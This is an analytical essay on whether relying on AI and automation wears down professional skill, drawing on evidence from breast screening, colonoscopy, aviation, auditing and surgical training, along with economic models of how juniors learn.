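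Screening is unusually well suited to separating routine work from judgment because every scan raises the same question, and a programme can later check many of the answers. AI has already screened for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 diabetic patients in which a system detected 87.2 percent of those with retinal damage and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of those without it.

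AI has helped doctors less with broader diagnosis. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez found, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, so the doctors evidently made little use of its better answers.

### When radiologists ignore the AI

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) draws on more than 500 hours of observing radiologists in a large American teaching hospital, over ten months starting in 2019. The study covered 40 radiologists in three departments, which used AI to help find breast cancer, find lung cancer, and judge the maturity of children's bones. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before clicking to see the AI's. The two opinions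 usually differed, and the AI gave no reasons.

The breast radiologists mostly dismissed the spots the AI marked. They glanced at them, recognised old scars or calcifications that hadn't changed for years, and moved on. One said, "I blow so many things off." They also kept their own suspicions when the AI had marked nothing. One called the AI "just another step for me to do". Each radiologist read more than 100 patients' scans a day, spending under three minutes per patient on average.

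When the AI marked a spot they hadn't noticed, the lung radiologists investigated it by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices of the scan, changing the contrast and looking up earlier scans. One radiologist examined three unexpected marks, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. Another was so used to the tool that when it stopped working, she put the case aside while she tried to get its results, then reluctantly finished the report without them.

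The bone specialists wanted to investigate when the AI disagreed with them, but they had only a single X-ray of a hand and a textbook with one reference picture for each year of age. The AI gave more precise ages, such as 11 years and 8 months. The specialists looked at the same pictures again, learned nothing new, and usually kept their first answer.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. The lung radiologists thought the AI found things they missed, so checking its marks made them more certain. They were under less time pressure than the breast radiologists. They could also view a lung scan in many ways, which let them check for themselves whether a mark made sense. All three tools were about equally opaque, and attitudes to AI were similar across the departments, so neither factor explains much of the difference. But the researchers can't tell how much each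 reason mattered, because they studied only three departments, which differed in many ways.

The researchers also couldn't tell whether the breast radiologists were wrong to ignore the AI, because the hospital lacked complete records of what later happened to patients. In one case, a radiologist recalled a woman for a spot the AI hadn't marked, and a colleague judged it benign after seeing further images. Following the AI might have spared her the visit. But busy people have good reason to stop checking a tool's marks when it keeps marking old scars. Newer tools may deserve more trust.

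Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when professionals don't examine the AI's output, their apparent collaboration with it is closer to automation. This is true of a radiologist who accepts the output without thinking, but one who ignores it is working without AI and loses only the moment it takes to click.

The fieldwork helps explain why MASAI's sorting is a sound design. The AI's marks on a scan help only if the radiologist takes them seriously, which requires time and a way to check them. But sending a scan to a second reader works even if neither reader trusts the AI.

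### When radiologists follow the AI into error

Other radiologists have trusted AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each scan came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
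|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared readings made with correct AI suggestions to readings made with incorrect ones, not to unaided readings, so part of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. A wrong rating also doesn't always change what happens to the patient. Only five of the radiologists were very experienced, so their advantage is uncertain. Even so, the drops are very large, and the suggestions were wrong often enough to give the radiologists ample reason for suspicion. They might have been even less careful with a more reliable system.

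Later research has found both harm and benefit. Sánchez reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when AI missed a cancer, and that doctors with training in AI still followed bad advice from a language model. The review treats this evidence as preliminary because it comes from single studies or weak designs. Gommers also led a 2025 eye-tracking study, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography*, in which 12 radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy scans better with AI than without it. With AI, they looked longer at the areas that contained cancer but at less of the breast overall. This saves effort when the AI has marked the right place, but it could lead radiologists to miss a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

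Radiologists at the American hospital saw the AI's opinion after they had made up their minds, while those in Dratsch's experiment saw it with the scan. Forming an opinion first may protect people from being misled, but it risks making them stubborn. The studies also differed in tools, workload and stakes, so the timing may not be the main reason the results differed.

MASAI's design is weakest when the AI gives a cancer a low score. Only one radiologist then reads the scan, without the AI's marks if the score is below 8, and that radiologist can see that the AI rated it low-risk. Under ordinary double reading, one radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce the number of readers or reassure the next one. The trial's results already include any cancers missed this way, and detection was still better overall. But the average would hide a rare type of cancer that the AI consistently scored low, much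 as good results for flights on radar could have hidden the trouble with small strips.

### Reading sorted scans for years

The MASAI trial enrolled women over about 20 months and compared two ways of reading their scans. It did not test how well the radiologists read without AI before and after working with it, as researchers have since done with endoscopists. Its results therefore can't show whether years of reading AI-sorted scans would make radiologists worse at reading alone.

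Radiologists' skills should decay less under MASAI's arrangement than if AI cleared scans by itself, because the radiologists still read scans of every kind. But on nine scans out of ten, they lost a colleague's independent opinion. When two radiologists read the same scan, either can learn from a disagreement that they missed something or worried about nothing. The scans with the highest scores still get two readers, and radiologists probably learn the most about cancer from disagreements on those. The other scans get only one, so radiologists lose disagreements from which they might have learned to worry less about harmless oddities.

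New readers could lose more from this sorting than experienced ones. At the British centre in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, inexperienced readers work in pairs with colleagues who have at least three years' experience. If the centre sorted scans as in MASAI, beginners would read most of their scans alone, unless the centre accepted a smaller reduction in workload to keep the pairs together.

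If AI cleared the low-risk scans, beginners would rarely see an ordinary healthy breast. Most of the remaining scans would also be free of cancer, but the AI would have classed most of them as unusual. Healthy tissue varies a lot, and a radiologist has to know that variation to recognise what doesn't belong. A beginner who had seen only suspicious-looking scans might recall too many women, or assume that only scans the AI would clear are normal.

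Practice on old scans could replace some of this experience. A hospital can have beginners read thousands of them, including ordinary ones, and immediately tell the beginners which women later developed cancer. This would give quicker and more reliable feedback than daily screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear. But practice readings don't have the consequences of real decisions, and the hospital would have to set aside time that it had hoped to save.

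EDITH will follow women for several years and count the cancers that each way of reading scans misses. It also plans to measure recalls, workload, and what staff and patients think of the AI. Its published outcomes don't include how well radiologists read scans without the AI.

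## Colonoscopy: detection skill after working with AI

A Polish study of colonoscopy tested whether doctors who work with AI get worse at working without it, which the breast screening trials did not test. Experienced doctors working without AI detected growths in fewer patients after AI was introduced than before.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining on a screen, mostly while pulling the tube back out. The doctor looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors miss 20 to 26 percent of adenomas in routine practice, and a higher share of small and flat ones. AI analyses the live image and marks anything that looks like a growth. The doctor decides whether each marked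 spot is a growth and what to do. The AI can mark only what the camera shows, so the doctor still has to steer the camera behind every fold.

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. In a Polish study that Healio (2025) summarises, cancer was less common among patients of doctors who had raised their rate from below 26 percent, but improvement made no difference among doctors who had started higher. The rate also depends on the patients, because men and older people have more adenomas, so it may fall because the doctor missed more adenomas or because the patients had fewer.

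### The fall in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres taking part in a trial of AI. The centres installed the system in late November and December 2021. From then on, the equipment switched the AI on for some days and off for others, on a random schedule. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from AI-off days in the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation, to let doctors get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience.

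| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. However, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and slightly more cancers (eight, up from six). If they were missing more growths, the additional ones were mostly the less dangerous kind.

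### What else could explain it

The study is observational. All four centres received the AI, so no comparison group shows what would have happened to detection without it.

The random schedule rules out the explanation that doctors saved the AI for difficult patients and examined the easy ones without it. But it doesn't ensure that the patients examined after installation were similar to those examined before. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The researchers could adjust for both differences, but they were less able to adjust for the reasons for the examinations, which they didn't know for more than a third of patients.

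Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been hurried or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Their count includes only diagnostic colonoscopies, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less. The suspension could also have changed the mix of patients, and those from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which could have shown whether they were rushing.

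The result with the AI switched on is also odd. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If it had done that in Poland and nothing else had changed, the rate on days with AI would have been about 36 percent. It was 25.3 percent, slightly below the rate before AI, though that difference could be chance. A change in the patients, or doctors searching less carefully in general, would have lowered the rate both on days with AI and on days without it.

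Much of the fall came from a few people. The detection rate of the five female doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while that of the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be chance. Rates also fell most at the two centres where they were highest initially. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one.

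Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it. That would be closer to a loss of vigilance than a loss of skill, and practice might not fix it. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when they used AI.

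Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole lining and deciding which growths matter. This is plausible, but better exposure should have raised detection when the AI was on, and the Polish detection rate with AI was no higher than before AI was introduced.

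In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but were not counted in the Polish detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues replied that the loss could be larger for these lesions because finding them takes more mental effort. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and said better trials must determine whether the effect is real.

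### Results from Norway and Japan

In a review, Sánchez looked for direct evidence of deskilling among doctors and found only the Polish study. Two other colonoscopy studies provide evidence against deskilling.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory results.

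| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve because three who seldom found polyps did few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the improvement disappeared once the researchers accounted for differences between the doctors. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a loss almost as large as the one in the Polish study can't be ruled out.

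Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, and the Norwegian paper suggests how both could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped and may have regained any skill they had lost. If so, a doctor whose AI breaks down for a day would be in the same position as the Polish doctors. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since it didn't help them find more polyps.

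The Japanese study did mix the two ways of working. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

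Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying result in the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, in groups of equal size. They suggest that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study hadn't measured. That is a reasonable defence, but such differences also make the study's reassuring result less certain.

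### A clinic where the AI is sometimes off

AI can raise detection while it is on and lower it while it is off. Whether a clinic gains overall depends on how often the system is unavailable. Let g be the gain in percentage points when the AI is on, d the loss when it is off, and u the share of colonoscopies done without it. Compared with never having had AI, the clinic's detection rate changes by:

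(1 − u) × g − u × d

The clinic gains as long as u is below g/(g + d). In the Polish study, d is 6 points if AI caused the whole fall.

The value of g is harder to determine. Budzyń and colleagues point out that many trials compare AI with the unaided work of doctors who also use AI. If those doctors' unaided work has already got worse, the trials measure g + d and overstate the AI's benefit.

A study by the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans, avoids this problem. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected facilities that received AI with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others, a difference of 4.9 percentage points between the two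 changes.

| Source of the gain | g | The clinic gains if the AI is off for less than |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials, if unaided doctors had lost nothing | 8.1 | 57% of colonoscopies |
| Veterans' facilities | 4.9 | 45% |
| Pooled trials, if unaided doctors had already lost 6 points | 2.1 | 26% |

A clinic whose system fails one day in 50 would therefore still gain under all three assumptions, but a hospital with AI in only half its rooms might not. On the Polish figures alone, no clinic would gain, because detection was no better than before even with the AI on. If a clinic gains on average, patients examined during a breakdown would still be worse off than if it had never bought the system, so it may be better to postpone examinations that aren't urgent.

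These calculations combine results from different countries, and g is not constant even within one hospital. In Montreal, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* found that the detection rate with AI was 49.9 percent in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9 percent in later ones. Without AI, the rate was about 40 percent all day. Many of the extra adenomas AI finds are tiny, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it.

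The veterans' study didn't test how well doctors performed without AI after they had used it. A quarter of the 124 doctors who answered its survey worried about relying on AI too much, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The VA has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will soon have no group of doctors who work without them.

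### Pilots who could still fly but lost track of the route

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although only two ever practised with all the relevant systems off. While descending towards the airport with no autopilot or computer guidance for the controls, they stayed on course in 47 of 48 assignments. They strayed from the assigned speed in 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot.

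The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to the next part of the route. They could still operate the older radio equipment. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, and six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

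The researchers also made instruments fail and secretly disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't work out what. When an altimeter lagged, 11 of the 16 pilots checked it against the others, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they inferred the decline from the pilots' training and lack of practice. The tasks may also have differed in difficulty, and a real copilot would have helped to catch errors. Still, the results are awkward for the usual split. The thinking decayed more than the manual work, although airlines expected pilots to keep checking the computer's navigation. Pilots who reported more thoughts unrelated to the flight made more navigation errors, which suggests that being responsible for a judgment doesn't keep it sharp unless the person keeps making it.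 (Pilots whose minds wander may also have been worse navigators to begin with.)

Practising the judgment separately may not be enough. Seven pilots said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. In colonoscopy, a doctor who only assesses the spots AI marks practises recognising growths but gets little practice in searching for them. None of these studies measured the two skills separately.

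### Scheduled practice without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend similar sessions for trainees. Neither letter cites a test of whether this works. (Early evidence on beginners is mixed with other questions about training, but Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI later did better in independent work, in a comparison of only six.)

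The Polish centres had, in effect, already tried regular practice without AI. After the AI arrived, doctors did 47 percent of their colonoscopies without it, far more than any practice schedule is likely to require. If AI did damage their detection skill, that much ordinary unaided work didn't prevent it. Deliberate practice with feedback might do better, since a doctor who misses an adenoma when working without AI usually doesn't find out. The Japanese doctors also worked both with and without AI, and their detection showed no sign of decline.

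Practicing without AI can also harm patients. If AI raises detection by 4.9 percentage points, about five patients in every 100 practice colonoscopies will leave with adenomas that the doctor would have found with AI.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want clinics to record detection with and without AI separately. This is sensible, but a clinic would need about 800 unaided colonoscopies before the AI and 800 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one. A clinic that does 2,000 a year and turns the AI off for 2 percent of them would take 20 years to collect the second 800. Clinics would get an answer much sooner by testing doctors on recorded examinations in which experts have already identified the growths. These tests would also give doctors immediate feedback without putting patients at risk, though they can't measure how well a doctor steers the camera.

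## Auditing: routine checks as training for judgment

The Polish endoscopists were already highly experienced when they began using AI. But junior auditors now join firms where software does some of the checks that their managers learned the job by doing. If those checks taught judgment, firms that automate them risk leaving junior auditors without that training.

### What juniors check and what seniors decide

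An audit is an independent examination of a company's accounts. Auditors traditionally tested samples because they couldn't check every transaction, and junior staff did most of the testing. If a company reports 40,000 sales, a junior might pick 60, find the order, delivery note, invoice and payment for each, and compare the dates and amounts. Juniors also ask banks and customers to confirm balances, and count stock in warehouses.

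Senior auditors decide how large an error would have to be to mislead investors, which parts of the accounts are most likely to be wrong, and whether to believe management's estimates. They also decide what the juniors' findings mean. For example, three missing delivery notes could mean that someone filed them carelessly or that the company invented sales.

In a 2026 speech, *From One Acorn to a Thousand Forests*, George Botic, a board member of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), explained how junior work is supposed to prepare auditors for senior work. Juniors carry out the procedures, their supervisors explain the reasons for them, and the juniors gradually develop their own judgment and scepticism. Speaking for himself, Botic doubts that auditors who skip this stage will know enough to review AI's work. Some may start their careers at what used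 to be senior or even manager level.

Audits already tend to go wrong on matters of judgment. The UK's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), reports in its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) that its inspectors keep finding problems in areas that need significant judgment and a willingness to challenge management, such as revenue and the value of assets. Losing the training that routine checks provide would therefore make an existing weakness worse. But the same finding shows that years of matching invoices haven't reliably produced good judgment.

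### Which checks software now does

The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) examined automated tools at Britain's six largest audit firms: BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC. The firms provided most of the information in spring 2024. Some tools for analysing revenue and journal entries (the individual records in a company's books) had been in routine use for several years. Newer tools used machine learning to scan every entry or sale and flag unusual ones. Firms used generative AI only for chatbots and similar aids. In the United States, some large firms told the PCAOB that staff could use generative AI for administrative documents and first drafts of memos, according to Going Concern's *The PCAOB asked big firms how they're using generative AI*.

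By July 2026, the FRC was finding that audit firms increasingly used AI to score transactions for risk and match evidence. The matching is close to the junior's work with invoices. FRC inspectors had seen little generative AI on individual audits, but some firms had begun using it to carry out audit procedures and write the documentation.

The newest uses of AI in auditing go beyond routine steps. ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements* mentions two examples from the regulator's 2026 guidance: summarising the minutes of board meetings, and reviewing contracts to test whether a company has recorded revenue correctly. A junior who reads a year of minutes may learn about a lawsuit or a quarrel between directors that nobody had asked about. If the summary omits it, the whole team loses that context, and the junior also misses an example of how such things are discovered.

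When software scores every transaction, juniors may still examine 60 sales, but these are now the 60 it scores as most suspicious. They will probably see more real problems and could learn faster from them. But they will see fewer ordinary sales and may find it harder to recognise what is normal for the business, as with beginners who read only the mammograms that AI can't clear.

The scores can also sort sales wrongly. If 400 of the 40,000 sales are fake, a random sample of 60 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. If the fraudster has made the fake sales look ordinary to the software, the 60 highest-scoring sales may include none. Software is likely to do much better with fakes that look odd. A firm could guard against both kinds of fake by adding a small random sample to the high-scoring sales, which would also give juniors some ordinary cases to learn from.

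### Do the tools improve audits?

All six firms in the FRC's 2025 review tested their tools before releasing them, for example by comparing a tool's output with the expected result. None formally measured whether the tools improved audits. They mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. The firms acknowledged that their tests might not cover the additional risks of AI, and were planning changes.

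A tool can match invoices perfectly without helping auditors find more misstatements. Auditors may spend the time it saves on harder questions, or the audit may become shorter and cheaper. Testing the software can't show which happens or whether juniors are still learning. Firms may have begun measuring these effects since 2024. The FRC plans to review how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI.

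Researchers outside the firms have found some evidence of benefit. *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?* (Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues, 2022) used the CVs of more than 310,000 people at the 36 largest American audit firms to estimate each firm's investment in AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in investment was associated with a 5 percent lower likelihood that a client would have to correct its published accounts, and with 7.1 percent fewer accounting staff after four years. The data predate generative AI, and firms that invest in AI may also improve in other ways. If the tools were responsible, these firms produced better audits but employed fewer people who could later lead audits.

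*Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that audit quality, as measured by PCAOB inspections, continued to rise across a broad range of firms in 2025. But the seniors on those audits mostly trained before generative AI, so the results are weak evidence about the loss of training. They also don't show that AI caused the improvement.

People at the PCAOB differ on whether judgment will stay with auditors. Vien reports in *The PCAOB should not be a black box, chair says* that the chair, Logothetis, called auditing part science and part art, and said the science might be automated but "the art is always going to come down to people". This is the usual argument for splitting routine work from judgment. Botic argued in the PCAOB's *In the Arena* that more efficient testing could free auditors for work that needs scepticism and critical thinking. But in the later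 speech on apprenticeship, Botic said that AI agents would undoubtedly come to exercise judgment in auditing too, and asked how much judgment auditors should hand over.

Botic had already warned in late 2025 that relying too much on AI could threaten auditors' scepticism, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). The evidence for this is indirect. An MIT Media Lab study that Botic cites in the apprenticeship speech was about people writing essays with ChatGPT.

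The PCAOB has been slow to act on its warnings. Christina Ho, another board member, said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on technology, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). The board has a research project on whether technology calls for new guidance or standards, but Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB to seek public input on standard setting agenda for first time* describes the project as old and without a fixed timeline. A new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026. It requires firms to understand what could harm the quality of their audits, and a firm could treat the loss of training as one of those risks.

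### When automation separates beginners from the best teachers

The economic models of dependent tasks treat each worker's ability to learn the job as given. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, asks where that ability comes from. In this model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts differ in skill, and much of what they know is tacit. A novice who works beside an expert acquires that expert's skill for the next period.

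Production needs an expert and a set of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks, and novices do the rest. Each novice works for one expert, but an expert who produces anything employs several. The least skilled experts can't hire novices profitably, so they produce nothing and teach nobody. The best experts pass their skill to several people each, and the next generation is more skilled than the last.

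Now suppose machines take over more of the routine tasks. The best experts need fewer novices for the same work, and the novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts who previously had none. Output rises immediately, because machines do the automated tasks better than novices did and more experts are producing. But more novices now learn from weaker experts and will later be weaker teachers themselves. Growth can therefore slow even if every novice still has a job and plenty of practice.

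A simplified version of the model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose there are as many novices as experts, and every expert who produces employs n novices. Then only the most skilled 1/n of experts produce. Suppose also that each time a skill level doubles, the share of experts above it falls to an eighth. (This is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3.) The average skill of the next generation is then higher by a factor of:

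n^(1/3)

The following figures are invented. Automation reduces the novices needed for each project from five to three, and an expert initially runs one project.

| | Novices per expert | Share of experts who teach | Rise in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 5 | 1/5 | 71% |
| After, with one project per expert | 3 | 1/3 | 44% |
| After, with two projects per expert | 6 | 1/6 | 82% |

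The last row shows how technology can speed up learning. If automation also saves experts enough supervision time, they can take on more projects and teach more novices in total. In this example, the best experts must run at least two thirds more projects to avoid teaching fewer people. Ide also finds that technology speeds up learning if it creates new tasks that need novices. In auditing, checking companies' environmental reports might provide such work.

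Employers and novices won't necessarily prevent the slowdown on their own. Novices would gain from paying to work for the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow it, because lenders can't repossess a skill if the borrower defaults. They can pay only by working for low wages, and wages can't fall below zero. When automation makes their work less valuable, they have less to offer in exchange for training. The best experts then cut places that were worth more to the novices than they cost to provide. Ide shows that the combined income of present and future generations can fall as a result.

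This also weakens the common reply that much junior work teaches nothing and nobody will miss it. Even photocopying may have given a firm a reason to have a junior work beside a good auditor, and a firm that automates it needs another reason to do so.

The model depends on strong assumptions. Growth continues indefinitely only if some experts are always far better than the rest and novices copy their mentors perfectly. In an extension, Ide allows some routine tasks to have no learning value. The evidence that AI is moving novices to weaker mentors is also limited. Ide cites studies in which young workers' employment has done worse in occupations more exposed to AI, and anecdotes about graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, but nobody has yet tracked where the affected workers went.

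If juniors in British auditing were pushed towards smaller firms in this way, they might learn from weaker work. The FRC found that only half of the audits it inspected outside the largest firms needed no more than limited improvements, a worse result than at the largest firms. However, inspection results vary a lot among the smaller firms, and they don't measure how well anyone teaches. A junior at a small firm may also do more varied work and spend more time with a partner.

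### Expertise as a stock that practice refills

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put more weight on doing the work than on who is nearby. They divide working time between tasks that are measured and codified and tasks that are not. Time spent on the first kind builds expertise that people use for the second, which includes checking what AI has done. Automating entry-level work therefore reduces the number of people who can later verify AI, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop".

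A profession's expertise takes time to run down. Suppose a profession has 100 units of expertise, loses a tenth of its total each year as people leave, and gains 10 units a year from junior work, so the total stays at 100. If automation halves the gain to 5, expertise falls to 95 after a year and about 80 after five years, and eventually levels off near 50. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a firm could automate its junior work, see no decline in quality for several years, and reasonably conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

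In Catalini and colleagues' model, this happens just as verification becomes more valuable. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing improves, but the cost of verifying the result falls much less because it depends on human time and experience. The stock of human experience also becomes less important, since experts turn what they know into training data for the systems that will replace them.

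The argument assumes that people must verify the work. Catalini and colleagues say that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because the systems may share blind spots. This concern is serious, but human auditors who trained at the same firm can share blind spots too. The paper also raises the possibility that machines will soon handle unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. If they do, a shortage of experienced people would matter less for catching errors, though someone would still have to decide whether to trust the machines.

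Its other main assumption is that routine work is what builds expertise. Changes in auditing before generative AI are a rough test of this. Some firms have moved work to cheaper teams abroad, and the FRC says firms increasingly ask these teams to exercise judgment, including on complex matters. This is consistent with the idea that routine checks teach people to do harder work. But firms may be giving the teams harder work simply because it costs less. The FRC asks firms to supervise the teams adequately, which may mean the teams' judgment is not yet good enough.

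### Two places an economy could settle

In a separate model of career dynamics, automation could have very different effects on economies that seem alike. Workers in the model gain skill from the tasks they do, and some become managers, who maintain the frontier of tasks. If people have a high capacity to learn, the economy can have two steady states, one with fast learning and one with slow.

Cheaper automation raises welfare where learning is fast, partly by increasing learning, but where learning is slow it can trap the economy at a low level of human capital. A shortage of skill can then plausibly sustain itself, because there are fewer skilled managers to maintain the work that others would learn from.

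The model's ideal policy taxes the profits from automation and subsidises spending on the frontier of tasks at the same rate. The model describes a whole economy, so an audit firm can't use it to work out which of the two states the firm is in. But it is a reason to be careful with evidence from one successful firm, since the same software could have a different effect at a firm where juniors were already learning little.

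### Surgeons who watched instead of operating

The best-known study of beginners losing practice to a machine comes from surgery. Matthew Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) draws on a two-year ethnography of robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, and on interviews about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. A surgeon controlled the robots' instruments from a console, and the robots didn't use AI to operate.

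In traditional open surgery, the senior surgeon needs an assistant. Trainees hold back tissue, then stitch, then gradually do more of the operation. With a robot, one surgeon can control both the camera and the instruments. Letting a trainee take over becomes a favour to the trainee that slows the operation, and many trainees mostly watched. They could finish training officially qualified in robotic surgery without being competent at it.

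A minority did learn, in ways that their hospitals discouraged or ignored. They specialised in robotic surgery early, and got less general training as a result. They practised on simulators, studied recordings of operations, and found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although the rules required more. These methods worked for some trainees but could put patients at risk, and because the best-placed trainees got most of the practice, others fell further behind.

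Beane could not randomly assign trainees to these methods, so those who succeeded may have been more determined or talented. Surgery also requires manual skill, which auditing doesn't. Even so, the study casts some doubt on one of Ide's assumptions. The trainees spent hours watching excellent surgeons who no longer needed their help, and most did not acquire the surgeons' skill.

An audit firm could create a similar problem without cutting any junior jobs. If software prepares the evidence and a manager reviews it, a junior can attend every meeting and never have to decide whether a document is suspicious.

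### Could something else teach judgment?

Repetition alone may teach little. Bonner and Walker (1994), in *The Effects of Instruction and Experience on the Acquisition of Auditing Knowledge*, taught people to work out what error in a company's accounts could explain an unexpected financial ratio. People did not gain this skill from practice without feedback. They did gain it when practice was followed by an explanation of the right answer, whatever kind of instruction they had received. Being told only the right answer helped those who had first learned why the rules worked, but not those who had learned just the steps.

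This supports the reply that firms could drop much of the junior work without harming judgment. A junior who matches 60 invoices without feedback may never find out that they accepted a fake one. The valuable part is the conversation with a supervisor who explains why one discrepancy matters and another doesn't, and a firm could keep that while automating the matching. However, the experiment was short and covered one analytical skill, so it can't show whether people learn scepticism the same way.

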